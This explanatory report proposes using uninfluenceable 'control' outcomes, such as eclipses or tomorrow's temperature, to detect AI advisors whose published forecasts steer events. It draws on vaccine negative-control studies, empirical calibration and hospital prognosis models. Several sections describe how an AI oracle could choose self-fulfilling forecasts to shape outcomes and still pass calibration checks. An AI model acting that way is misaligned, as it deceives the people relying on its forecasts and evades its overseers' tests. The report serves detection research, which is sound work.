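# Using uninfluenceable outcomes as controls to detect forecasts that steer events

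## What the comparison is and what it is meant to detect

Some forecasts change the events they predict. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority would set off economic activity that would alter the predicted outcome. He thought forecasts of natural events did not have this problem. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of later research on the question, call the effect performativity; a plainer word is influence. The contrast between natural and social events suggests a way to look for influence in a forecaster's record, including the record of an AI system whose answers many people read. One compares forecasts about outcomes the forecaster cannot affect with forecasts about outcomes it might affect, and checks whether the two records differ by more than the difficulty of the questions explains.

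Suppose a great many people consult the same AI advisor, and one day it answers four questions. Will the Moon cover the Sun over Luxor on 2 August 2027? Will tomorrow's high in Chicago pass 20°C? Will a certain regional bank still be solvent at the end of the month? Will the governor win re-election?

The eclipse and the temperature are control outcomes because people who read the forecasts can't change them. No one can move the Moon, or warm or cool the air over a city by tomorrow, although a person could tamper with the thermometer. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works on how forecasts affect outcomes, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) note that this feedback is less common in weather prediction than in areas such as product recommendation and medical diagnosis. The bank's failure and the election are influenceable outcomes. If the advisor puts the risk of failure at 60%, depositors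 may withdraw their money, which may cause the bank to fail. A regulator may also respond to the forecast by arranging an emergency loan that saves the bank. An election forecast can win a candidate votes from people who like to back a winner, or lose the candidate votes from supporters who think the race is safe and stay at home.

### The reaction function

Let p be the probability that the advisor announces, and let f(p) be the probability of the event once people have heard the announcement. We call f the reaction function. For the eclipse, f is flat because the announcement doesn't affect whether the Moon's shadow arrives. For the bank, f may rise with p if the announcement prompts depositors to withdraw their money, so that an announced risk of 60% raises the true risk to, say, 75%. It may instead fall if the regulator intervenes before they do.

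A forecast is self-consistent if it is correct after publication, so that f(p) = p. A flat reaction function has exactly one such forecast. Other reaction functions can have several, and they have at least one if they are continuous. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with three. In it, a founder asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which affects how much money and effort go into the company. If the system announces 0.1, the chance of success becomes 0.1, and if it announces 0.9, the chance becomes 0.9. An announcement of 0.8 also comes true, but only precariously.

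Heitzig gives a formula for f, which lets us calculate what happens between these values. If the system announces 0.4, the chance of success becomes about 0.31. If the system then corrects its forecast to 0.31, the chance falls to about 0.23, and further corrections lead down to 0.1. The value 0.8 is unstable because repeated corrections move a forecast slightly below it down to 0.1 and one slightly above it up to 0.9.

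The facts about the startup do not determine which number the system should give, because those facts depend on the announcement. Heitzig argues that picking 0.1 or 0.9 is a decision about the founder's future, and that a capable system could learn to use any rule for choosing between them to influence that future. Heitzig's remedy is to have the system report a set of probabilities, fixed by a rule laid down in advance, so that it has nothing left to pick. Rubi and Johannes describe the same problem on the Alignment Forum, where they discuss "oracle" AI systems that only answer questions. In their example, a highly trusted oracle forecasts share prices. People buy if it forecasts a rise and sell if it forecasts a fall, so either forecast comes true.

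### Influence, steering and intention

Influence is a causal effect of a published forecast on its outcome. It exists whenever f is not flat, even if nobody intends it. Steering is narrower, because it requires that an advisor give a forecast because of its effect on the outcome. The advisor may weigh that effect at the time, or its training may have rewarded forecasts that had such effects. An advisor that tells every founder last year's average success rate influences startups without steering them.

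Influence can still enter a forecaster's score, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show with a simple identity. When a new forecasting model replaces an old one, its error after release equals its error on the world as the old model left it, plus the change in error that its own release causes. A model can therefore do well by fitting existing conditions, which they call learning, or by pushing the world into a state where its errors are smaller, which they call steering. Their use of "steering" is broader than this report's, because it includes pushes that lower the error by accident. Such a push becomes steering in the narrower sense when somebody selects the model for the reduction in error, or trains it on a signal that includes that reduction.

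A statistical record can give direct evidence only of influence, not of steering. Suppose two advisors both tell the founder 0.9, one because it follows a fixed rule for breaking ties, the other because its training favoured cheerful answers that came true. Their records would be identical. At most, a record could raise a suspicion of steering, for example if an advisor facing many questions like the founder's always gave the answer that suited its developer.

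Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, are somewhat more hopeful about detecting intention. They distinguish a system that predicts the effects of its own answers from one that chooses its answers in order to have effects. They hold that intention, though hard to be sure of, can be recognised statistically, because it reliably produces an outcome that behaviour not aimed at it would almost never reach. That would help detect an elaborate plan that takes many coordinated forecasts, but it would help much less with a forecast about one bank that was already in trouble. They also want the training process itself to be indifferent to the consequences of the predictions, and they concede that this is hard to certify from a system's outward behaviour.

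Showing that an advisor intended an outcome requires further evidence. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a testable definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that some other action would also bring it about would make that action just as good for the agent. Alice waters her plants so that they grow, and she would stop if they were sure to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still set the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction is a side effect. To apply this definition to the advisor that announced a 60% risk of bank failure, a tester would set up a situation in which the bank fails whatever the advisor announces, and see whether the advisor still prefers to announce 60%. Ward and colleagues use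 a behavioural version of the definition to infer the intentions of language models and reinforcement learning agents, so the question can be investigated. But this requires experiments on the advisor, not just a list of past forecasts and outcomes.

### What makes an outcome a control

It is easy to say that nobody can move the Moon. For less obvious cases, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, provide a formal criterion. They write do(F) for the act of publishing a forecast F, as distinct from merely noticing that someone published it. The distinction matters because forecasts and outcomes go together for innocent reasons: a competent advisor predicts failure for banks that are already failing. An outcome Y, given some condition A, is forecast-invariant if

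P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

for every forecast F. In words, once A is fixed, the choice of forecast makes no difference to the probability of Y. If there is no condition A at all, this is the flat reaction function again.

Their example is a forecast of Covid-19 cases. The forecaster publishes the probability p that many people will fall ill. Policymakers impose social distancing if p is above one half, and in this stylised world distancing always works. A forecast of 0.7 is wrong because it brings distancing and few cases, and a forecast of 0.3 is wrong because it brings no distancing and many cases. Every other forecast also fails, because the reaction function f(p), the probability of many cases once p is published, drops from 1 to 0 at one half and never equals p. The forecaster could instead publish two conditional forecasts: many cases for certain without distancing, and few for certain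 with it. Policymakers would then choose distancing, few people would fall ill, and both forecasts would be correct. The forecast would still affect how many people get Covid, but only by changing the policy.

An influenceable outcome can therefore yield a control if one conditions on the action through which the forecast works. Boeken and colleagues prove that the causal diagram alone guarantees forecast-invariance if and only if the condition A blocks every path between forecast and outcome. If the forecast frightens some people into staying at home whatever the government decides, for example, it affects the case numbers by a second path, and conditioning on government policy is no longer enough.

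An easier method, which Boeken and colleagues mention in a footnote on Covid forecasting, is to forecast over a horizon too short for new policies to matter. The horizon also affects whether weather is a good control outcome. Tomorrow's temperature is a good one, but the average temperature of the 2060s may not be, because, as Perdomo (2025) points out in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, climate forecasts shape policies that affect later weather.

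### Scoring the two records

An advisor is calibrated if events to which it gives 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for its other probabilities. An advisor that gives the long-run average for every question is calibrated but tells its readers almost nothing. It lacks resolution, the extent to which the events it rates likely happen more often than the events it rates unlikely.

The Brier score takes account of both. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all questions. Lower is better. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out the standard way of taking it apart:

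Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the announced probabilities and the frequencies that followed, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall frequency. Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus itself, which is the score a forecaster would get by always announcing the overall frequency.

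Suppose the advisor forecasts twenty events. It gives ten of them a 20% chance, and two happen. It gives the other ten an 80% chance, and six happen. Overall, eight of the twenty happen, or 40%. Reliability is the average of (0.2 − 0.2)² and (0.8 − 0.6)², which is 0.02. Resolution is the average of (0.2 − 0.4)² and (0.6 − 0.4)², which is 0.04. Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The Brier score is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22, a little better than the 0.24 the advisor would get by forecasting 40% for every event.

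The uncertainty term depends on the questions, not on the forecaster's skill. It is near 0.25 for twenty close elections and zero for twenty questions about whether an eclipse will arrive on schedule. An advisor with no influence will therefore score far better on eclipses than on elections, so the raw difference between the two scores is not evidence of whether an advisor is steering events.

Calibration alone is also a poor guide to an advisor's motives. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies an expert whose client checks past forecasts for calibration. It shows that truthful forecasts pass the check, but that other strategies can also pass and benefit the expert more. For example, suppose a fund has a 20% chance of beating the market on half of all days and a 60% chance on the rest, and the client invests whenever the forecast is at least 40%. An expert who wants the client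 to always invest can say 40% every day. The fund will beat the market on 40% of days, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they have no resolution.

### The test and its two signals

Before anyone knows the outcomes, a tester sorts the questions into control and influenceable outcomes, based on whether a published forecast could affect the outcome and not on how well the advisor forecasts it. The advisor publishes forecasts for both groups, and the tester scores each group separately once the outcomes are known. The control score shows how accurate the advisor is when publication cannot matter. The tester uses it to estimate how well the advisor would have forecast the bank and the election if no one had been listening, which nobody can observe. This estimate is fair only if the two groups are about equally hard to forecast. Most of the method's problems come from that condition,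 and sealed forecasts, which nobody can act on, are one way to reduce them.

Suppose the twenty questions above were control outcomes, and the advisor gives the same probabilities on twenty influenceable questions that would have turned out the same way if left alone. Its record on the influenceable questions will be better than expected if people's reactions make the forecasts come true, and worse than expected if people react by preventing what it calls likely and neglecting what it calls unlikely.

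| Outcomes | Events among the ten given 20% | Events among the ten given 80% | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2 | 6 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Influenceable, self-fulfilling | 0 | 8 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Influenceable, self-defeating | 4 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

Uncertainty is 0.24 in every row. The self-fulfilling forecasts have less than half the Brier score of the controls but the same reliability, so a tester who looked only at calibration would miss them. A different split of the score makes the change easier to see. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) uses the variance of the forecasts, the variance of the outcomes, the covariance between the two, and the difference between their averages. Only the covariance differs across these three rows. It is 0.06 for the controls, 0.12 for the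 self-fulfilling forecasts and zero for the self-defeating ones.

A laboratory experiment has shown that predictions can become more accurate without any skill. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, had 201 people play five rounds of a game based on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. In each round a player took either Box B alone or both Box A and Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an "AI" had predicted that the player would take it alone, and otherwise it was empty. There was no AI. The prediction was always "both boxes" for one randomly chosen group and always "Box B" for the other. Over the five rounds the accuracy of these predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, because more players in the "both boxes" group took both boxes. The predictions influenced players but did not steer them, since they were arbitrary and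 never changed.

Players in that group who kept choosing Box B alone kept finding it empty, though, and that may have been the cause. It gave them a good reason to stop, whatever they believed about AI. The experiment is better evidence that people's reactions can improve a forecaster's record than that faith in the forecaster causes the improvement.

Forecasts can also influence outcomes without producing a visible gap between the two records. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can learn to publish forecasts that change outcomes and still pass demanding calibration checks, so an observer might conclude it is "just a great predictor". The same forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, an advisor could give every contest a 50% forecast, and announcing it could turn every contest into a toss-up. The advisor would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25,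 and would look to a tester like an honest forecaster answering hard questions. Finding no difference between the two records is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts had no effect.

Epidemiologists use a similar test to look for bias in their studies. They check negative control outcomes, which the treatment cannot affect. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies this idea to predictive algorithms. The tester picks something that a valid model should not predict well and counts strong performance on it against the model. The closest published method for detecting influence itself, in *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), uses no control outcomes. It varies the predictions, much as a randomised trial varies treatment, to see whether the outcomes change. Searches in December 2026 found no published trial of the whole comparison, with an AI advisor, both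 kinds of outcome and a statistical test of the gap between them. Evidence on whether it would work therefore has to come from fields that have tried parts of it.

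## Vaccine studies: checking a treatment against deaths it could not prevent

Epidemiologists have long used one part of this comparison, the control outcome, and influenza vaccination is one of their clearest cases. Many observational studies had reported that older people who got the vaccine were much less likely to die during the influenza season than those who didn't. The people in these studies had chosen whether to get vaccinated, so the two groups might have differed in health from the start.

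In *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, Jackson and colleagues (2006) studied 72,527 people aged 65 and over across eight years, comparing deaths among the vaccinated and unvaccinated before, during and after the influenza season. A vaccine can't prevent many influenza deaths when hardly any influenza is circulating, so deaths before the season served as the control outcome. If the two groups had been equally healthy, the relative risk in that period (the risk of death among the vaccinated divided by the risk among the unvaccinated) would have been close to 1.

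| Period | Relative risk of death (95% interval) | Relative risk of a hospital stay for pneumonia (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the season | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) | 0.72 (0.59–0.89) |
| During the season | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) |
| After the season | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |

Vaccinated people were 61% less likely to die before the influenza season began, when the vaccine had no influenza deaths to prevent, and the gap narrowed once the virus arrived. The sensible explanation is that healthier people were more likely to get the vaccine. Someone with a few weeks to live probably won't go out for a flu shot. This may also be why the gap narrowed over the winter, since the sickest of the unvaccinated died early and left the two groups more alike.

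Jackson and colleagues concluded that the bias was large enough to account for the whole apparent benefit during the season. As a rough check, suppose that the vaccine did nothing, that the difference in health faded at a steady rate, and that the season fell midway between the periods before and after it. The relative risk during the season would then be √(0.39 × 0.74), or about 0.54, close to the observed 0.56. But the answer depends heavily on how fast the difference faded. If the bias alone would have given a relative risk of 0.67 by the time influenza arrived, the vaccine could account for the rest of the drop to 0.56, a 16% cut in deaths. The control outcome is therefore good evidence that the large estimates were wrong, but only weak evidence that the vaccine does nothing. *Enhanced Estimates of the Influenza Vaccination Effect in Preventing Mortality*, a later cohort study in Navarre,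 Spain, happens to report the same 16% reduction, or one death prevented for every 328 people vaccinated, but it was also observational.

Researchers usually adjust for such differences statistically, but here adjustment made the bias worse. When Jackson and colleagues adjusted for the diagnoses in people's medical records, every estimate moved further from 1. Perhaps people who often see a doctor get both more diagnoses and more vaccinations, so the adjustment treats the vaccinated as sicker than they are. Adjustment also raised the apparent benefit in *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases*, a study of about 140,000 older people in Manitoba, Canada, and the benefit was again larger before the season than during it. Before the season, people in Manitoba who skipped the vaccine after getting it two years in a row had odds of dying 2.45 times those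 of people who never got it. Presumably many of them skipped it because they were already very ill.

The systematic review *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* recounts two objections to this reading. Nichol and colleagues pointed out that vaccination is common among frail patients, which counts against the idea that a frail, unvaccinated group explains the results. Hak and colleagues suggested that some influenza circulates in the months around the season and can kill people months after they fall ill, so deaths outside the season would not be a clean control. Their suggestion could explain a small benefit outside the season, but not easily one that is largest before the season starts.

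Wong and colleagues then reanalysed one of the databases with an instrumental variable, a factor that makes some people more likely to get the vaccine but doesn't otherwise affect their health. This imitates random assignment, and the off-season "benefit" disappeared. A 2008 study led by Michael L. Jackson instead used the control period to test an adjustment. MDedge, a medical news outlet, reported that before any adjustment, vaccinated people seemed to have a 40% lower risk of pneumonia in the period before the season. After adjusting for frailty, the researchers found essentially no effect in that period, which gave them some reason to trust the same adjustment during the season.

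### The conditions a control must meet

Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen set out the general method in 2010 and popularised the term "negative control" in epidemiology. The vaccine case fits a causal diagram with four arrows:

- frailty → vaccination
- frailty → death before the season
- frailty → death during the season
- vaccination → death during the season (the effect that researchers want to measure)

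The diagram has no arrow from vaccination to death before the season, so any association between them must come through frailty. Frailty also affects deaths during the season, so the same bias must be present there.

*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers, restates the two conditions this argument needs. The treatment must not affect the control outcome, and the control outcome must share its sources of bias with the outcome of interest. Deaths from lightning would meet the first condition but not the second, because frail people are no more likely to be struck. A study could find no association between vaccination and lightning deaths and still be badly biased by frailty.

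The first condition can also fail in ways that are easy to overlook. Guidetti, Pereda and Severnini found that air pollution raises hospital admissions even for non-respiratory illness, because a surge of respiratory patients congests the hospitals. Economists have used these admissions as a control because they assumed that pollution sends people to hospital mainly with breathing problems. The effects of a forecast could spread in a similar way. If an advisor makes a forecast about one bank, a tester might use the solvency of another bank that the advisor never mentioned as a control, but a run on the first bank can frighten depositors at the second.

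If a control outcome is associated with the treatment, something is wrong, though the association doesn't necessarily reveal what. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, point out that measurement error or missing data can produce the association, as confounding can, and that the main result may be unbiased even when the control is biased. Finding no association is weaker evidence still, because the study may be too small to detect the bias, two biases may cancel out, or the control may share only some of the causes that matter. Bots and colleagues therefore advise researchers to write down beforehand which bias they are looking for, its expected direction, and what they will count as a null result.

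Researchers seldom explain why their controls are suitable. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, in which 43.5% did not specify the type of bias they were addressing and only 4.3% gave reasons for thinking that the control shared it. No statistical test can settle whether a control shares the bias, so readers must take the control on trust when a paper gives no reasons.

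### Many controls: empirical calibration

A handful of controls can leave a researcher unsure what to conclude. One study of childhood illness and multiple sclerosis included three controls that nobody believes cause the disease: a broken arm, concussion and tonsillectomy. Two of the three had a statistically significant association with it. That could be a reason to discard the study, or to believe only the effects larger than those of the controls, but the two associations might also have been due to chance.

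In *Interpreting observational studies*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014) proposed empirical calibration, which uses dozens of controls and treats each as a sample of the bias that the study design tends to produce. In one example, they tested whether sertraline, an antidepressant, causes bleeding in the upper digestive tract. Their analysis of American medical records gave an odds ratio of 2.2 (95% interval 1.9 to 2.5, p < 0.001). They then ran the same analysis on 46 other drugs that, as far as anyone knows, don't cause such bleeding, and 33 of them showed a statistically significant increase in risk.

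The correction takes a few lines of arithmetic, with odds ratios converted to natural logarithms so that they can be added and subtracted. (The controls here are drugs rather than outcomes, but the arithmetic is the same.)

1. The logarithm of 2.2 is 0.79, and the interval implies a standard error of about 0.07.
2. Across the control drugs, the bias has an estimated mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.35, after allowing for the sampling error in each estimate. A mean of 0.90 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.5, so the typical harmless drug looked slightly worse than sertraline.
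3. Subtracting the average bias leaves 0.79 − 0.90 = −0.11, an odds ratio of about 0.9.
4. The uncertainty now has two parts, which combine as √(0.35² + 0.07²) = 0.36. The 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.8.

The corrected estimate is only 0.11/0.36, or about 0.3, standard errors from zero, so it is no longer evidence against sertraline. Schuemie and colleagues report a calibrated p-value of 0.71. The interval in step 4 assumes that the bias is the same whatever the true size of the effect. OHDSI's *Empirical calibration of confidence intervals*, a guide to software for the method, lists this assumption as one of the available options.

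More patients would hardly have narrowed the interval. With an unlimited number, the 0.07 would shrink to zero but the 0.35 would remain, so the interval would still extend by a factor of about two in each direction. Results can also be unreliable when the average bias is close to zero. In a second example, on the tuberculosis drug isoniazid and liver injury, the average bias was −0.05, but the standard deviation was 0.54, and half of the 34 usable controls were falsely significant in one direction or the other. Isoniazid itself had an odds ratio of 4.0 and remained significant after calibration (p = 0.01).

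Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues later tested the method on confidence intervals in *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies* (2018). They repeated four published analyses with about 50 control outcomes each, such as ingrowing nails in a comparison of two blood thinners. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. For the control outcomes, where the true effect was zero, the ordinary intervals did so between 30% and 88% of the time, depending on the analysis, and the calibrated ones between 92% and 98%. To create controls with a known nonzero effect, the researchers added simulated cases of ingrowing nails to the records of patients on one drug until the risk had, say, doubled, and checked whether the analysis found the doubling. They think about 30 controls might work nearly as well as 50.

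Calibration makes false alarms rarer but missed effects more common, and its benefits depend on the choice of controls. Schuemie and colleagues don't require each control to have exactly the same bias as the outcome of interest, but they do require all of them to come from the same distribution of biases. In the 2014 paper they warn against using a meaningless variable, such as the last digit of a person's zip code, as a control. It would have no bias, and a set of such controls would make any study look trustworthy. Bots and colleagues note that calibrated p-values are no more reliable than ordinary ones when the controls don't represent the bias in question.

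### How economists use the same checks

Economists use control outcomes mostly to test instrumental variables. For example, Martin and Yurukoglu studied whether watching Fox News makes people vote Republican. Because people watch low-numbered channels more, they compared places where Fox News had a low channel number with places where it had a high one. But cable companies may have given Fox News lower numbers in conservative areas, which would bias the comparison. Martin and Yurukoglu therefore checked the 1996 Republican vote, which later channel positions could not have changed, and found no sign that it was associated with those positions.

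*Negative Control Falsification Tests for Instrumental Variable Designs* (Danieli, Nevo and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 140 highly cited papers published in five leading economics journals between 2013 and 2023. About half (51%) ran a falsification test. Of those, 75% used control outcomes, and 24% used control instruments, which resemble the real instrument but have no effect on the treatment. The median paper with a test used 3.5 control variables, and 35% used just one, far fewer than calibration needs. Political scientists run similar checks, called placebo tests, and *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* (Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, 2023) shows that these have become more common.

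The worst fault Danieli and colleagues found concerns control instruments. Nunn and Qian used American wheat harvests to study whether food aid affects conflict in the countries that receive it. They used orange harvests as a control, since the United States doesn't send oranges as aid. But good weather helps both crops, so if wheat affects conflict through food aid, orange harvests will also be associated with conflict, even though the study is sound. The test of the orange harvests should therefore hold the wheat harvest fixed, as Nunn and Qian's did. Only 24% of the papers with such tests did this. The rest risked a false alarm, which may have led some economists to abandon sound studies.

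A tester of forecasts could make a related mistake. Suppose the advisor publishes a 60% risk that a bank will fail, while a rival working from the same accounts makes the same forecast but keeps it sealed. The published forecast starts a run and the bank fails. The sealed forecast then scores better too, although nobody read it. A tester who used the rival's score to measure accuracy without influence would set the baseline too high and underestimate the effect of publication.

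### From vaccines to forecasts

The parts of the vaccine study map onto a test of a forecaster roughly as follows.

| Vaccine study | Test of a forecaster |
|---|---|
| Getting the vaccine | Publishing the forecast |
| Death during the influenza season | An influenceable outcome, such as a bank failure |
| Death before the season | A control outcome, such as tomorrow's temperature |
| Frailty, which affects vaccination and both kinds of death | Anything that affects which forecasts get published and how accurate both kinds are |
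| No bias: a relative risk of 1 before the season | No bias: published and sealed forecasts of control outcomes score equally well |

The last row requires a benchmark, which the simple comparison of two records lacks. Jackson and colleagues knew what the relative risk before the season ought to be, because they had unvaccinated people to compare with. If an advisor publishes all its forecasts, there is no untreated group. If some forecasts on each subject are sealed, the tester can use them as the benchmark. Published temperature forecasts should be no more accurate than sealed ones, because publication can't affect the temperature.

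Sealed forecasts would also let the tester detect the equivalent of healthy people choosing vaccination. If the advisor's developer publishes the forecasts it is surest of and withholds the doubtful ones, published election forecasts will be more accurate than sealed ones even if they don't influence any voters. If the developer selects temperature forecasts the same way, the published ones will also be more accurate than the sealed ones, and the tester will know not to attribute the whole difference on elections to influence.

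Weather works as a control in that example because the bias comes from a habit that applies to both subjects. Most sources of error are specific to one subject. Temperature forecasts go wrong because of gaps in atmospheric measurements and the limits of the simulation, while election forecasts go wrong because the polls missed some voters or people changed their minds. If the developer buys better polling data and uses it mainly for the forecasts it publishes, the published election forecasts will improve but the temperature forecasts won't, and a tester using weather as the control would mistake the effect of better polls for influence. Tomorrow's temperature is then not much better as a control than the last digit of a zip code. With an AI advisor, the subjects also differ in other ways, such as how well the training data covers each one.

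Jackson and colleagues chose a control much more like the outcome they were studying: deaths among the same people a short time earlier. The closest equivalent in politics may be an election after voting ends but before anyone counts the votes. Nobody can change a vote by then, but the advisor still relies on the same opinion polls and can make the same mistakes about turnout. Last month's unemployment rate could likewise serve as a control for next year's, because it is already settled before the statistics office publishes it. These controls are imperfect, since exit polls make late forecasts easier and the recent past is usually easier to estimate than the future.

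Since no single control will match, a tester could use many kinds, as empirical calibration does. Suppose that across twenty kinds of control question, published forecasts have a Brier score 0.02 lower on average than sealed ones, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between kinds. A difference of 0.05 on elections would then be only one standard deviation above the average, which is poor evidence of influence however many elections the advisor has forecast. The tester could also change some of the recorded outcomes of published control forecasts to agree with the forecasts, as was done with the ingrowing nails, and check that the test detects an influence of known size. But the twenty kinds would have to include questions like the uncounted election. If they were all about temperature, rainfall and wind, the spread might be very small, and the tester would be too confident that any larger difference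 on elections was influence.

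## Hospital prognosis models: forecasts that stay accurate because they come true

In many hospitals, a forecast of a patient's health affects whether they get a treatment, much as people's actual health did in the vaccine studies. Prognostic models estimate, for example, how likely a patient is to survive the next six months or to have a heart attack, and doctors use the estimates to decide whom to treat. Sometimes they treat the patients with the worst outlook, for example by prescribing cholesterol-lowering drugs to people at high risk of a heart attack. When a treatment is scarce or has serious side effects, they may instead keep it for the patients with the best outlook. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for instance, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that would probably be futile.

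Reserving treatment for the patients with the best outlook can make a bleak forecast for the others come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model used to help decide who gets venovenous ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Doctors don't offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, and the model puts people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant in that group. Their survival may then get worse because they no longer get ECMO. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, nobody will notice, because nobody is trying it on them.

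*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes "transformative" prophecies, which change the outcome, from "operative" ones, which change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw a ventilator from a patient who would have died anyway, the forecast affects how the patient dies but not whether they survive, so the reaction function is flat. In both kinds of case, the hospital's records show a poor forecast followed by a death, so doctors can't tell from them which kind they had.

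### An example with radiotherapy

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a model that harms patients and still looks successful. In their hypothetical example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients to relieve their symptoms. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that forecasts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. Unfortunately, fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The centre has withdrawn it from the people it helps and kept it for the people it doesn't.

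In a hypothetical example, a centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, of whom 70 survive six months with or without radiotherapy, and 100 with fast-growing tumours, of whom 50 survive with it and 30 without it. The model learns from records of a period when everyone got radiotherapy, so it forecasts 70% survival for the first group and 50% for the second. The centre then gives radiotherapy only to patients whose forecast is above 60%.

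Medical researchers usually judge such a model by its discrimination, meaning how well it ranks patients. The standard measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"). Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Discrimination resembles resolution, but it depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every forecast would leave the AUC unchanged while ruining the model's calibration.

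With only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of deceased patients who had fast-growing ones. Before the centre uses the model, these shares are 70/120 and 50/80, which gives an AUC of 0.60. Afterwards both are 70/100, which gives 0.70.

| Stage | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | Forecasts (slow, fast) | AUC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
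|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 70%, 50% | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| After deployment | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 70%, 50% | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| After retraining | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 70%, 30% | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

When the centre starts using the model, twenty more patients die and the model gets better at ranking patients. The Brier score doesn't change, because a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether the patient lives or dies. Only the reliability term gets worse, since 30% of the second group now survive instead of the forecast 50%.

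### What van Amsterdam and colleagues proved

Their first main result is that a model can harm patients and keep good discrimination after deployment. It rests on three assumptions:

- Before deployment, the hospital treated everyone or no one.
- After deployment, it treats patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, and this gives the two groups different treatment.
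- The mix of patients stays the same.

Under these assumptions only one group's treatment changes, so the two groups' outcomes move either apart, which raises the AUC, or closer together. van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises. This is looser than the usual sense, because the individual forecasts need not come true. In the radiotherapy example, patients with fast-growing tumours do worse than the model predicted.

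They also show that the model will always be self-fulfilling if the treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely in either group and no outcome is certain, however well or badly the model ranked patients beforehand. When the outcome is survival, the first condition requires only that the treatment never does harm. The AUC then rises both when the hospital previously treated everyone and when it treated no one, but only the first case hurts patients, because those with the worse outlook lose an effective treatment. In the second case, patients with the better outlook gain the treatment and their survival improves.

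A model's AUC can fall because the model is helping patients. Suppose 100 people have a 30% risk of a heart attack and another 100 have a 10% risk, and none of them takes a preventive drug. A model identifies the first group, doctors prescribe them the drug, and their risk falls to 15%. The drug has prevented 15 heart attacks, but the two groups are now harder to tell apart, so the AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might stop using it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest reconsidering disappointing results with this possibility in mind, such as those Wong and colleagues reported for a widely used sepsis model, though such results may simply mean that a model is bad.

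In simulations, they varied the size of the treatment's effect and how much it differed between the two groups, and kept the cases in which the treatment helped on average. Harmful self-fulfilling models with good discrimination appeared even without extreme effects or large differences between groups, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The data were artificial, so the results don't show how many hospitals have such a model.

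The second main result concerns models that are calibrated on the historical data and lead doctors to treat the two groups differently. Such a model will stay calibrated after deployment if and only if, in each group, either the treatment hasn't changed or it has no effect. A model that stays calibrated has therefore made no difference to anyone's outcome. It might still help a family to plan, but van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that it is useless for treatment decisions.

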